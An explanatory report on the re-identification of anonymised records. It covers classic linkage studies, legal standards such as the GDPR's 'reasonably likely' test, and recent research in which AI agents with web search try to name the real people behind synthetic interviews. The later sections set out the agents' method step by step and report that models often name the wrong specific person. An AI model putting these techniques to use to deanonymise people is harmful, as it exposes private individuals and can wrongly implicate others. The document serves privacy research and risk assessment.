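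The clues behind the 99 percent figure came from the same records that the algorithm was searching for, so the figure does not measure how well the method links two independent sources. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method with public ratings from the Internet Movie Database. They used only a few dozen users, to comply with the site's terms, and found strong matches for two. The best records for those two users scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, while nearly all the other users had gaps of 2 or less. Gaps of 28 and 15 are hard to explain by chance, but the researchers had no ground truth, meaning verified identities to check the matches against. The sample was also too small to estimate how many users the method could identify. More recent studies have given the Netflix task to AI agents and used the algorithm as a baseline for matching online accounts.

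### Language models inside record linkage

All these methods need a way to tell whether two values agree. Comparing letters works for "Steele" and "Steel", but poorly for "Robert" and "Bob", and hardly at all for a Russian name and its English form. Language models learn many such equivalents from their training text, so researchers now use the models to compare values.

*EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) introduced a program that does this in two stages. For each record, the program first searches the other file for candidates. One search uses an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Another looks for shared runs of letters. The program then ranks the candidates with a cross-encoder, a language model that reads two records together and scores how well they match. The program runs on the researcher's own computer and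 searches only the file it is given, so it is not an agent.

In an early test, Dasanaike linked California political candidates to their entries in a voter file. EnsembleLink correctly matched 99.0 percent of the candidates. A method called fuzzylink, which uses a large language model to label example pairs, correctly matched 96.5 percent, and fastLink, a standard implementation of the Fellegi-Sunter method, correctly matched 23.0 percent.

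That large advantage disappeared on tidier data. In October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested a revised EnsembleLink on 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025. Each method had to find these voters among a million records by name and year of birth, and permanent voter numbers showed which matches were correct. In a second version, one voter in five had no matching record.

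The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its links that are right) with recall. The last column shows how often the method wrongly linked a voter who had no true match. Splink is another implementation of Fellegi-Sunter, and Jaro-Winkler is a simple measure of how similar two strings of letters are.

| Method | F1, all voters present (%) | F1, one in five absent (%) | Absent voters linked to someone (%) |
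| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnsembleLink | 97.5 | 96.1 | 6.5 |
| fuzzylink | 97.1 | 96.9 | 1.0 |
| Splink | 97.4 | 95.3 | 8.8 |
| fastLink | 96.7 | 95.6 | 1.8 |
| Jaro-Winkler | 96.9 | 95.9 | 4.5 |

The classical methods did nearly as well as those with language models. Even fuzzylink's small lead in the second version is doubtful, because its language model had labelled pairs from the test data. When Dasanaike trained fuzzylink on separate data, its score fell to 94.3, the lowest of all. The main difference from the candidate test is probably that the voter records had a year of birth and kept first, middle and last names in separate fields, whereas the candidate records had little more than a name to compare.

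Language models improved matching much more when the two files used different languages. Dasanaike matched names of people, organisations and places in six languages to their English forms, and EnsembleLink scored 75.9 against 5.5 for fastLink. EnsembleLink was much less reliable when the English file had no correct match for a name, and linked 34 percent of those names to a wrong entry.

Dasanaike also had an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with web search, do the checking that Fellegi and Sunter left to people. It reviewed 100 of the cross-language matches, half of them from the quarter where EnsembleLink's confidence was lowest. It reached no verdict on about a third, mostly obscure names or names shared by several people or places. Its verdicts on the rest were right more than nine times out of ten.

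The voter and candidate tests are easier than re-identification because the records include names. The most common full name on the Texas list, Maria Garcia, belongs to 1,914 of 7.9 million voters, or about 1 in 4,100. Agreement on even that name can multiply the odds of a match by about 4,100, compared with 53 for sex and postcode together in the hospital example. Without names, the North Carolina test would have had only the year of birth to compare. In Texas, the most common birth year fits about one voter in fifty, or 20,000 people in a file of a million. Ansolabehere and Hersh concluded that correct matches between databases are "highly unlikely" when the records omit names and give only the year of birth.

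## What people achieved when they tried to name real records

In 2010, researchers working for the US health department tried to name real patients from records that gave little more than age, sex and a rough location. The records met Safe Harbor, the standard in the federal health privacy rule that cuts birth dates to years and ZIP codes to three digits. NIST's *De-identification of Personal Information* reports that the researchers received 15,000 hospital admission records of Hispanic patients and compared them with a marketing company's file of 30,000 people. They estimated that the file covered about 5,000 of the patients.

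They then looked for records that were unique on age, sex and three-digit ZIP code. They found 216 in the hospital data and 84 in the marketing file, and 20 records matched across the two. Only two of the 20 matches were right, according to slides published by NCVHS (2016), a federal advisory committee on health statistics. Those two were 0.013 percent of the patients, or 0.04 percent of the 5,000 whom the register covered. Later papers credit the test to Kwok and Lafky.

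The earlier calculations on incomplete registers would predict the 18 wrong matches, because about 25,000 people in the marketing file were not among the patients.

### The Personal Genome Project

Records with full birth dates are easier to name. The Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' DNA and medical histories under a number instead of a name. In September 2011 its website had 1,130 public profiles, and 579 of them included a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. In *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) tried to name those 579 people.

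They had three sources: a sample of voter registrations from a data broker, which they estimated to be 72 percent complete; a public records website; and the profiles themselves, because some participants had uploaded files with their own names in the filenames. The project's staff scored the results.

| Source of the name | Names found | Right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter registrations from 2011 | 130 | 93 |
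| Public records from 2013 | 156 | 87 |
| Names in participants' own files | 103 | 82 |
| All three combined | 241 | 84 to 97 |

The combined score is 84 percent under a strict rule that counts "Jim" as wrong for a man called James, and up to 97 percent if nicknames count as right. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the strict rule marked 18 percent of the names found in participants' own files as wrong, and those names are unlikely to belong to anyone else. Depending on the rule, the researchers correctly named between 35 and 40 percent of the 579.

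*Forbes* reported that the researchers had re-identified more than 40 percent of a sample of "anonymous" participants. Jane Yakowitz Bambauer, a law professor, objected that people whose names were in their files had never been de-identified. In *Press and Reporting Considerations for Recent Re-Identification Demonstration Attacks*, Barth-Jones (2013) excluded the 80 or so people whose names the researchers had found only in filenames, which left 161 named people. After allowing for errors, he estimated that the researchers had correctly re-identified 23 to 27 percent of the sample. He added that the names in the files may have helped them avoid wrong matches elsewhere.

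His figure may be too low. The voter list produced 130 names and the website 156, with 74 names in both, so birth date, sex and ZIP code alone seem to have produced 212 different names, or 37 percent of the profiles before removing errors. But adding another 74 names that appeared only in files gives 286, which is 45 more than the combined list contains. Some profiles may have received two different names, or one of the counts may be wrong. Barth-Jones also noticed that the numbers did not add up, which is why he gave a range.

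Even 37 percent is well below Golle's estimate that 63 percent of Americans are unique on these three fields. The voter register's incomplete coverage explains much of the gap. If participants registered to vote at the national rate, a 72 percent sample of registrations would have included only about half of them. Participants had also entered their details between 2006 and 2011, and some had moved by the time the researchers searched. This probably reduced matches most in the public records search, because its data was the newest.

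The project had never promised anonymity. Volunteers had to pass an exam on the risks before joining, and the consent form warned that others might identify them. After the study, the Personal Genome Project (2013) told all participants to consider themselves identifiable, and said it would work on letting them add their names and photographs to their profiles.

### Hospital records and newspaper stories

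In Washington State, Sweeney started with people's names and looked for their records, as she had with Weld. For $50 she bought a state file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011, which gave each patient's sex, ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. She used newspaper stories instead of the voter list, and found 66 from that year about people in hospital, most involving road accidents or assaults. After she removed patients treated in other states, 81 people remained.

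She looked up their ages and ZIP codes in public records, and a program searched the hospital file for stays that fitted each story. If nothing fitted, it searched again without one or two of the details. It found exactly one record for 35 of the 81 people, or 43 percent. Another 21 people matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. Ten of the 35 records included venereal disease, drug or alcohol use, or other sensitive matters, although most of them concerned road accidents.

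Sweeney writes in her summary that an independent third party verified all the matches, but her detailed account describes a smaller check. A Bloomberg News reporter chose 14 of the 35 people, reached eight by telephone and found that all eight matches were correct. This is encouraging but limited evidence about the other 27. If only 70 percent of the matches were right, eight chosen at random would all be right about 6 percent of the time.

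Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no training in computing, statistics or medicine to investigate five difficult cases. The worker had two days, a set of candidate hospital records and whatever she could find for free online. She found a record for all five. A footballer's record had the ZIP code of his club instead of his home, and a congressman's had that of his campaign office. For a skydiver, other news stories gave his age and showed that he lived in another state. An exact join would have missed these records, but a person could work out why and look for the right value.

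*Risks to Patient Privacy* describes similar tests in two other states. In Maine, 69 of 244 people in news stories matched a single hospital record, and in Vermont 16 of 47 did. When the researchers reduced the Maine data to the level of detail that Safe Harbor allows, the number of unique matches fell to eight.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about three months of web searches by some 657,000 users. It had replaced each user's name with a number but left the searches unchanged. Within days, two *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

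The reporters identified her by reading her searches, without joining the log to a second file. Her searches included tradespeople in her small town, homes sold in her subdivision and several people with her surname. When the reporters contacted her, she confirmed that the searches were hers. Any one of the searches could have come from thousands of people, but they all had the same user number, so the reporters could tell that they came from the same person.

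The success rate is unknown because the reporters did not try to identify a fixed sample of users. Accounts differ on how many people they identified. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) counts one, while NIST says several. As a consequence of the incident, AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company dismissed the employee responsible and released no more data of this kind.

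*Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions, which included the death of a 26-year-old woman. The broadcaster found her in published obituaries, contacted her family and broadcast a story about the drug. Obituaries are another source that a data holder checking for risky columns might not have considered, even if it had thought of voter lists.

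### Why the rates differ so much

El Emam and colleagues searched for every attempt to re-identify real people published up to October 2010, excluding studies of genetic data. They found 14, of which 11 gave enough information to calculate a success rate. The average rate was 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 48 percent. For health data alone, it was 34 percent, with an interval of 0 to 74 percent.

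These averages are a poor measure of the risk to a typical record. They are almost the same as the plain average of the studies' rates, so naming 18 of 20 cancer patients in one study counts about as much as naming 2,400 of 4.4 million social network users in another. Pooling the records instead gives about 11,200 named out of 5.2 million, or 0.2 percent.

That figure is misleading too, because the review often divides by everyone in the file, including people no one tried to name. It records the Weld case as one success out of 135,000, although Sweeney was looking for only one person. Barth-Jones does the same with the Washington study, adding the five cases solved by hand to the 35 automatic matches and dividing by all 648,384 hospital stays to get about 1 in 16,200. He points out that a person is more likely to be struck by lightning in their lifetime. But Sweeney tried to find only 81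 people, and if she had read twice as many newspapers, his figure might have doubled without any change in the data.

NIST distinguishes three goals that help to explain the disagreement: finding a particular person known to be in the file, showing that at least one person in it can be named, and naming as many people as possible. The identifications of Weld and the Washington patients are examples of the first, the AOL case is an example of the second, and the federal test is an example of the third. The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

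| Study | Records in file | Tried | Named | Right, % of file | Right, % of those tried | Right, % of names checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal Genome Project | 1,130 | 579 | 241 | 18 to 21 | 35 to 40 | 84 to 97 |
| Washington hospital stays | 648,384 | 81 | 35 | 0.005 | 43 | 100 |
| Federal Safe Harbor test | 15,000 | 15,000 | 20 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 10 |

For Washington, the percentages of the file and of those tried assume that all 35 matches were right, although the reporter confirmed only eight.

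The studies also differed in how much detail the data holder had left in. The Genome Project profiles had full birth dates and the Washington file had ages in months, while the federal test had only ages in years. In Maine, unique matches fell by 88 percent when only the hospital data changed and the people and news stories stayed the same. That result isolates the effect of this detail better than a comparison between studies can.

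The register's coverage also matters. In the federal test, the marketing file included about a third of the patients. In Washington, every person searched for had been in hospital, and the state file contained virtually every hospital stay, so it almost always included the right record.

Eleven of the 14 studies in the review checked their matches in some way. Without a check, the federal researchers could have reported 20 successes instead of two.

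### The argument over de-identification

El Emam and colleagues found that only two of the 14 attempts, the federal test and a British study of census records, used data that met an existing de-identification standard. Both had few confirmed matches. They think the other 12 show only that people can re-identify badly protected data. The Future of Privacy Forum says the same of the Weld, AOL, Netflix and Genome Project cases. Barth-Jones thinks it unlikely that anyone could have named a single Genome Project participant from Safe Harbor's version of the three fields. He also quotes the Bloomberg reporter who worked with Sweeney as saying that the Washington investigation would have been impossible if the state had followed Safe Harbor.

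However, the count of two depends on the reviewers' standard for proper protection, which was the American health privacy rule. The two do not include a German study from 2001, also on the reviewers' list, in which researchers named 29 of 273 people (11 percent) in data described as "factually anonymous". In German law, that term means that identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

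Sweeney has two replies. First, much of the data in circulation does not meet the standard. Of the 33 American states that sold or shared hospital data at the time of her study, only three followed Safe Harbor, and the privacy rule did not require the others to. Second, the federal test covered only the fields she had used in the Weld case, which Safe Harbor was designed to make less precise. The test could not show whether other fields in the same records might identify people.

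Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested that second point in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, using data from a study of indoor pollution in 50 Californian homes. The data omitted names and addresses but included birth years and details of the houses, such as the number of rooms and the year of construction. One team of researchers tried to name the participants without knowing who they were. A second team, which knew the participants' identities but not the first team's method, scored the results. The first team bought a property tax file for one of the neighbourhoods, Atchison Village, for $35. The file listed similar details beside each owner's name, and the team correctly named eight of the 32 participants who lived there, or 25 percent.

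This is strong evidence that Safe Harbor can fail when a file contains unusual fields, but less useful for estimating how often. With a sample of only 32 people, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 42 percent. All of them lived in one small neighbourhood, so the attackers had few houses to choose from. The attackers also held two preliminary rounds with the scorers before settling on their method, and the feedback may have improved it. When the data gave birth years in 10- or 20-year ranges, the attackers correctly named only one of the 32.

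Defenders of the standard answer that it was never meant to remove all risk. Deven McGraw, then a US health privacy official, told Health Data Management that critics who expect zero risk misunderstand its purpose. *No silver bullet* argues that the relevant test is whether de-identification can withstand people deliberately trying to defeat it, and concludes that it cannot. The Maine figures fit both positions, because reducing the detail prevented most of the unique matches, but eight people still each matched a single record.

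The published studies may not be typical of real attempts. El Emam and colleagues suspect that researchers rarely publish failed attempts, which would make the average too high. Successful attempts can also go unpublished. The reviewers mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry, which nobody would want to admit in print. The 18 cancer patients in their list come from an Illinois court case in which the state health department confirmed that Sweeney had named children from their type of cancer, ZIP code and date of diagnosis. The court sealed her method, so other researchers could not examine it.

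Both sides also have commercial interests in the outcome. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) adds to their review that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company whose risk assessment tool the Future of Privacy Forum recommends. Barth-Jones notes that another company, Privacert, uses risk assessment software that Sweeney patented.

None of this shows how safe de-identified text is. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that none of the six attempts on health data in the review involved doctors' notes or other clinical text. It also found no published method for re-identifying people when researchers work in a secure system that stops them from linking the data to other sources. That is some reassurance for hospitals that control access to their data, but it does not apply to an interview or forum post that anyone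 can copy into a search engine.

### Testing with a motivated intruder

Regulators and statistical offices have tried to make re-identification attempts a routine check before data is released. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, described a "motivated intruder" test in its 2012 code on anonymisation and kept it in guidance published in 2025. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. The test assumes the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and may question people likely to know more. It does not assume hacking skills, specialist equipment or a willingness to commit burglary.

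Sweeney's temporary worker came close to this description. She was resourceful and good at using the internet but had no technical training. However, Sweeney had shown her solved cases and given her the candidate records, which a real intruder might not have.

An intruder who already knows something about a person can be a greater threat than one with no prior knowledge. NIST's list of possible intruders includes experts, employees of the organisation that holds the data, and the "nosy neighbor", a friend or relative who already knows some of the facts. A neighbour may recognise someone from a detail that a stranger could not find in any public source. A test with a single intruder therefore shows only how well the data withstands that kind of intruder.

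The Office for National Statistics, which runs the census in England and Wales, tested its 2011 census tables by having its own staff act as intruders. Before it had released all the tables, it asked them to look for people they could identify, using the internet and what they knew about friends, relatives and neighbours. They identified some people correctly, but many of their claims were wrong, partly because the office had deliberately swapped some households' records between areas. The office decided that intruders would be unsure enough of their claims for the tables to be safe to publish.

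In a British study published in 2003 and included in El Emam and colleagues' review, researchers acting as intruders compared a sample of census records with a household survey. The survey was available only under strict conditions, so they had better data than most outsiders could get. They found 219 unique matches and another 112 cases with two candidates. The researchers never learned anyone's name, but the statistical office, which knew who the people were, confirmed eight matches. If the office checked all 219 unique matches, fewer than one in 25 was correct.

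Another British test was less reassuring. In 2016, Mark Elliot and colleagues at the University of Manchester and the Office for National Statistics published the results of a simulated attack on two social surveys available only under licence. They combined information from several websites with purchased commercial data. They concluded that such an attack would be possible if the surveys were open to everyone, and recommended that data holders run this kind of test before deciding whether to make data open.

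### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under European law, too, whether someone is identifiable depends on what a realistic intruder could do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. According to recital 26, an explanatory passage in its preamble, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the data holder or another person. The relevant factors include cost, time and available technology.

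The EU Court of Justice explained the limits of this standard in 2016, in a case about the German politician Patrick Breyer and the internet addresses of visitors to government websites. It held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. A remote mathematical possibility of finding someone is therefore not enough to bring data under the law, but the law still covers data with the names removed if an ordinary search would restore them.

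In September 2025 the court considered whether the answer can differ from one holder of the data to another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the board could connect the codes to the people. Several shareholders and creditors complained that the board had not told them Deloitte might receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, upheld the complaint. A lower court annulled the supervisor's decision in 2023.

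The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that coded data is personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people who wrote the comments. The board still had to tell those people about Deloitte, because the board could identify them when it collected their comments. The court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. This applies to interviews and forum posts too.

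Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if a later recipient had such means. In early 2026 the EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal went further than the court's rulings and would narrow the definition of personal data.

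The ruling makes it important for a test to specify who holds the data and what other information they can use. Deloitte had the comments but not the board's key. Someone who publishes a file on the web has to consider anyone who might reasonably try to identify the people in it, and everything else online that they could use to do so.

The field studies give some idea of what that effort costs. The Cambridge voter list cost $20, the Washington hospital data $50 and the Atchison Village property file $35. Sweeney found a public records service offering unlimited searches for $40 a year. The more expensive part was the work of a person who could read the stories, notice what did not fit and look elsewhere. The temporary worker solved five cases in two days. Because the legal standard takes account of current technology, an AI agent that did this work cheaply could make people identifiable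 in an unchanged file that had previously counted as anonymous.

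## How an agent gets from clues to a name, and where this departs from file matching

An agent trying to name the author of an interview or forum post works much like Sweeney's temporary worker. It reads the text, looks things up online, picks a likely person and checks whether that person fits. But the worker had a set of hospital records to choose from, whereas an agent on the open web has to find its own candidates.

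*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* describes how an agent tries to identify the person behind a search history like those AOL released. The agent reads the searches and infers a rough profile, such as a likely job, location and interests. It then looks for public pages about people who fit, narrows them to a few, and seeks further evidence for one of them. Finally, it gives a name or abstains.

Binette and Steorts divide file matching into four stages: lining up the columns the files share, grouping similar records into blocks, deciding which records belong together, and merging those that do. Re-identification doesn't need the merging stage, because the link supplies the name. The table compares the other three stages with what an agent does.

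| Step | Matching two files | An agent on the open web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the clues | Line up the columns that both files have | Infer details such as job, place and dates from free text |
| Search | Compare only records in the same block, such as one postcode | Write queries and open some of the results |
| Form a candidate | Score each pair of records in the block | Take a name from a page or from model memory |
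| Check | Add up fixed weights for agreement and disagreement; staff review unclear pairs | Look for more about the candidate and compare it with the remaining clues |
| Answer | Link, non-link or possible link | One name, several names or none |

An agent can go through the middle steps several times, or start with a name from memory and search only to check it.

### The AgentDoxx test

The most detailed evidence on these steps comes from *AgentDoxx*, a test that Jianing Wen and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University described in October 2026. They created 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities they knew. All had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and invite questions, and had linked to web pages about themselves.

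A language model listed details about each person from those pages. Another model, instructed to hint at names and employers without stating them, used the list to write an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. Two more models flagged possible problems, and human reviewers removed the remaining identifiers. The reviewers took out every personal name and the names of companies the speaker had founded, but could leave in the names of companies where the speaker only worked.

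Thirty people tried to distinguish 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones that Anthropic had published, and they were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings for reasoning and search. Eleven could search the web, and the other four used the same models without search. The researchers instructed each model to identify the speaker. Models with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers blocked any results from r/IAmA itself. The five best configurations solved 47.0 to 48.3 percent of interviews. An interview counted as solved if the right name was among the candidates the model listed, so these figures do not measure how often any one name was right.

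They also don't apply to the general public. Everyone in the sample had chosen to publicise themselves and had at least one working web page. More than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or chief executives, professors or actors. The sample is therefore a poor guide to the average person's risk, but it is useful for studying search because there was something to find about everyone in it.

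### Clues without columns

File matching needs details arranged in columns. Binette and Steorts explain that if a file gives someone's address in a sentence, the matcher must first split it into a house number, street, town and state. *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023), which reviews methods for merging databases, does not cover paragraphs of text.

An interview cannot be split up this way, because speakers mention different kinds of detail. One may describe a career change and a home town, another a prize and a thesis topic. The *AgentDoxx* interviews stated 30.8 percent of the details on the researchers' lists, implied another 21.6 percent and left out the rest. An agent has to notice which remarks are clues and work out what the indirect ones mean. If it misreads a clue, every search based on that clue starts from a mistake.

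The clues were also spread unevenly through the interviews. The first of the eight answers, in which speakers described their working day, contained 47.7 percent of all the details.

Clues in a text also tend to be correlated. Suppose a city has a million residents, 1 percent of them are nurses, and 90 percent of the nurses are women. Then 9,000 residents are female nurses. Someone who treated job and sex as independent would assume that half the nurses were women and get 5,000. Fellegi and Sunter's weights have the same problem with correlated columns, but a matcher can measure the correlation in the files, while anyone working from free text has to think of it.

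### Nobody knows who else fits

A voter list shows how many voters share a birth date, but no list shows how many people fit an interview. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, introduced a method called BRANCH that uses a language model to estimate the number. It multiplies a population by a series of shares:

people who fit = population × share with the first detail × share of those with the second × …

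The method calculates each share among people who already have the earlier details, so it can account for overlaps like the one between nursing and sex. Without the method, models often missed such overlaps. One model treated autism and social anxiety as unrelated, although social anxiety is much more common among autistic people.

Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, and its estimates were within a factor of five of the reference answer about 73 percent of the time. The reference answers were also estimates, made by annotators whose method was off by an average of 22 percent on groups of known size. BRANCH is accurate enough to warn someone that a post is risky, but when it estimates one person, there could easily be five. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) uses BRANCH protectively, to measure how revealing a query is before it goes to an outside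 model.

Even an exact count of the people who fit the clues would not show how many of them are visible online. Suppose five people fit the clues in an interview and an agent finds only one of them. If that person is no more likely than the others to have given the interview, the match has a one in five chance of being right, however well the person's web page fits the clues.

In file matching, blocking leaves some people out, but the matcher can see how many records each block contains. An agent's queries also exclude most of the web, but nobody can count the people those queries leave out.

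### Why a birth date is a poor search term

In the hospital example, birth date supplied 14.7 of the 20.5 points of weight. It works well in a join because both files have a column for it and a program can compare every row. A web search instead returns pages that resemble the words in the query. Few pages show an ordinary person's birth date beside their name, and a query for a postcode and sex would match far too many pages. A good clue for searching has to be rare and appear, in similar words, on a page that gives the person's name.

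Research topics often meet both conditions. Counting only high-confidence answers, the *AgentDoxx* configurations named an average of 51 percent of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. The researchers say this is because a professor's university, field and publications are indexed online and together fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of a cast. That is plausible, but the models also had less to work with in the actors' interviews, which contained 25 percent of the details on the actors' lists, compared with 44 percent for journalists.

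Registers with birth dates still exist, but a web search rarely reaches them. According to Ballotpedia's *Twenty-one states and D.C. have open availability of voter files* (2026), 21 states and Washington, D.C., let almost anyone request or buy their voter file. The other 29 states restrict who can get it, how they can use it, or both. Eight states provide the file free to people who qualify. Thirty states and Washington, D.C., charge at most $1,000, and ten charge up to $10,000. In older estimates from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Available Voter File Information*, the file cost $20 in Alaska and $37,000 in Alabama.

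Many voter files no longer give full birth dates. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024) includes a state-by-state table last updated in January 2023. According to the table, at least 20 states and Washington, D.C., withhold all or part of the birth date from ordinary requesters, and many of them release only the year. Seven states list the full date among the details they release, though some give it only to registered voters or political groups. Most of the other entries don't make clear whether the full date is released. Two states let the public view the statewide list on a screen at a government office but forbid copying it.

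The table can also miss what local offices release. For Massachusetts, it mentions only names and addresses. But according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Access to Voter Information*, the public voter list still includes each voter's date of birth, and people can request it from local election offices. It doesn't mention sex, though a first name usually reveals it. The statewide list is not a public record. Someone could probably still get a Cambridge list much like the one Sweeney used to find Weld, but an agent limited to web search would not find it. If a person obtained the list and gave it to an agent, the task would become file matching again.

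### Finding the right page

The hardest step in *AgentDoxx* was getting the speaker's name to appear in the search results. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Terra at its higher reasoning setting, retrieved the name for 53.3 percent of interviews, while the weakest configurations with search retrieved it for less than 30 percent. Once the name had appeared, the models identified the speaker in 91.2 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Terra's overall accuracy was 48.1 percent.

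The 91.2 percent figure probably overstates how well models recognise a stranger's page. Sometimes the name appeared in the results because the model had already thought of it and searched for it. The people a general query finds are also likely to be those with the most distinctive details. The study also found that models were right more than 99 percent of the time once they had searched for the speaker by name. That figure needs the same caution, because a model has usually found good evidence for a name before searching for it.

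Failures at this stage can harm other people. When the right name was in the results but the model failed to pick it, the model named another specific person 81.6 percent of the time.

### Names from memory

Unlike a join, a language model can produce a name without looking anything up. With search turned off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, three open-weight models that anyone can download, correctly named 15 to 28 percent of the *AgentDoxx* speakers. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, named 2.8 percent.

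To see what search added, the researchers recorded when each correct name first appeared in the search results and when the model first used it in a query. If the model searched for the name before it appeared in the results, or in the same round of queries, it could not have read the name in those results. They call this corroboration, because the model was checking a name it already had. If the name appeared in the results first and the model then searched for it, they call it discovery. In the remaining correct answers, the model never searched for the name.

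They then ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash again without search on the interviews in each group.

| Model | Group | Share of all interviews (%) | Still correct without search (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Corroboration | 22.4 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 | Discovery | 19.1 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Corroboration | 20.9 | 80 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Discovery | 20.8 | 18 |

The large difference between the groups suggests that the order of events is a good but imperfect guide to where a name came from, since some names that looked like discoveries were also in the model's memory. Across both groups, memory alone was enough for about half of the successes. The other three leading configurations, two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra, relied more on searching, with three to five times as many discoveries as corroborations. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, so accuracy alone would not have revealed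 this difference.

The results from memory may be unusually high because of how the researchers chose the sample. They could keep r/IAmA out of the search results but not out of the models' training data, which may well have included the posts in which these people introduced themselves. A model is less likely to identify someone from memory if that person has never posted a similar introduction.

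### Each search depends on the last

A file matcher applies the same rule to every pair in a block, so the order of the records makes no difference. An agent chooses each new search based on what it has already read. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) calls this adaptive sampling because the way the agent searches affects which evidence it opens. The paper introduces a correction that uses the documents an agent read to estimate what the whole pool supports. For one publicly available research agent, this method reduced the error by 60 percent compared with averaging the opened documents. The correction requires a specified pool of documents, which an open-web search for a person does not have.

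Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much an agent's early steps affect its answer. They gave ten models questions about fictional people and events, each with a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents to search. In one experiment, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models more likely to choose the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it, the order of the evidence had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

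In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, mainly because its searches found less of the evidence for the right answer. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the agents stated their own first guess. That setup is closer to re-identification, where the agent usually comes up with the candidate. None of these tasks involved finding a person from an interview, so the results show that an early mistake can affect a search, but they don't measure how often it leads to a wrong name.

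Small differences in the queries can also change the outcome between runs. Before building *AgentDoxx*, its researchers ran agents on Anthropic's real interviews, which have no ground truth. The agents could name different people for the same interview, especially when the speaker had a common job. The researchers therefore accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs.

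The models in *AgentDoxx* that searched more were not generally more accurate. Some sent all their queries in a single round, while others went through nearly six rounds, reading the results each time. The five most accurate configurations were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, although their average time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds. GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned off took 13 seconds and was 38.9 percent accurate, while GPT-5 Mini at high effort took 127 seconds and was 38.7 percent accurate. *AgentDoxx* concludes that the additional searching in these configurations took time without improving identification.

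That conclusion comes from comparing different models, which also differ in what they remember and how well they write queries. Within a single model, more reasoning effort raised accuracy. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 24.8 to 38.7 percent as its average number of rounds went from 2.0 to 6.7, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose 9 points with less than one extra round. At higher effort, both models searched for the speaker by name in about a third of interviews, up from 0.1 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The number of searches may therefore matter less than whether the agent uses what it has found to write a better query.

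### When a clue does not fit

In the hospital example, a postcode mismatch took 3.3 points off any pair's total. An agent judges each mismatch as it arises and can often find an explanation for it.

Wen and Li saw this when they tested a defence that replaced some interview details with false ones. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate whom the other clues supported. They were right to discount the contradictory details, which were false. Sweeney's worker had done much the same with the footballer's ZIP code. The danger is that an agent can discount a wrong candidate's mismatches in the same way, with no fixed limit on how many.

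An agent can read contrary evidence and still not change its answer. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with wrong suggestions, one model, MiniMax M2.5, opened a document supporting the right answer in most trials but still appeared to adopt the user's wrong answer in 45 percent of them. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-Next, by 23 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence.

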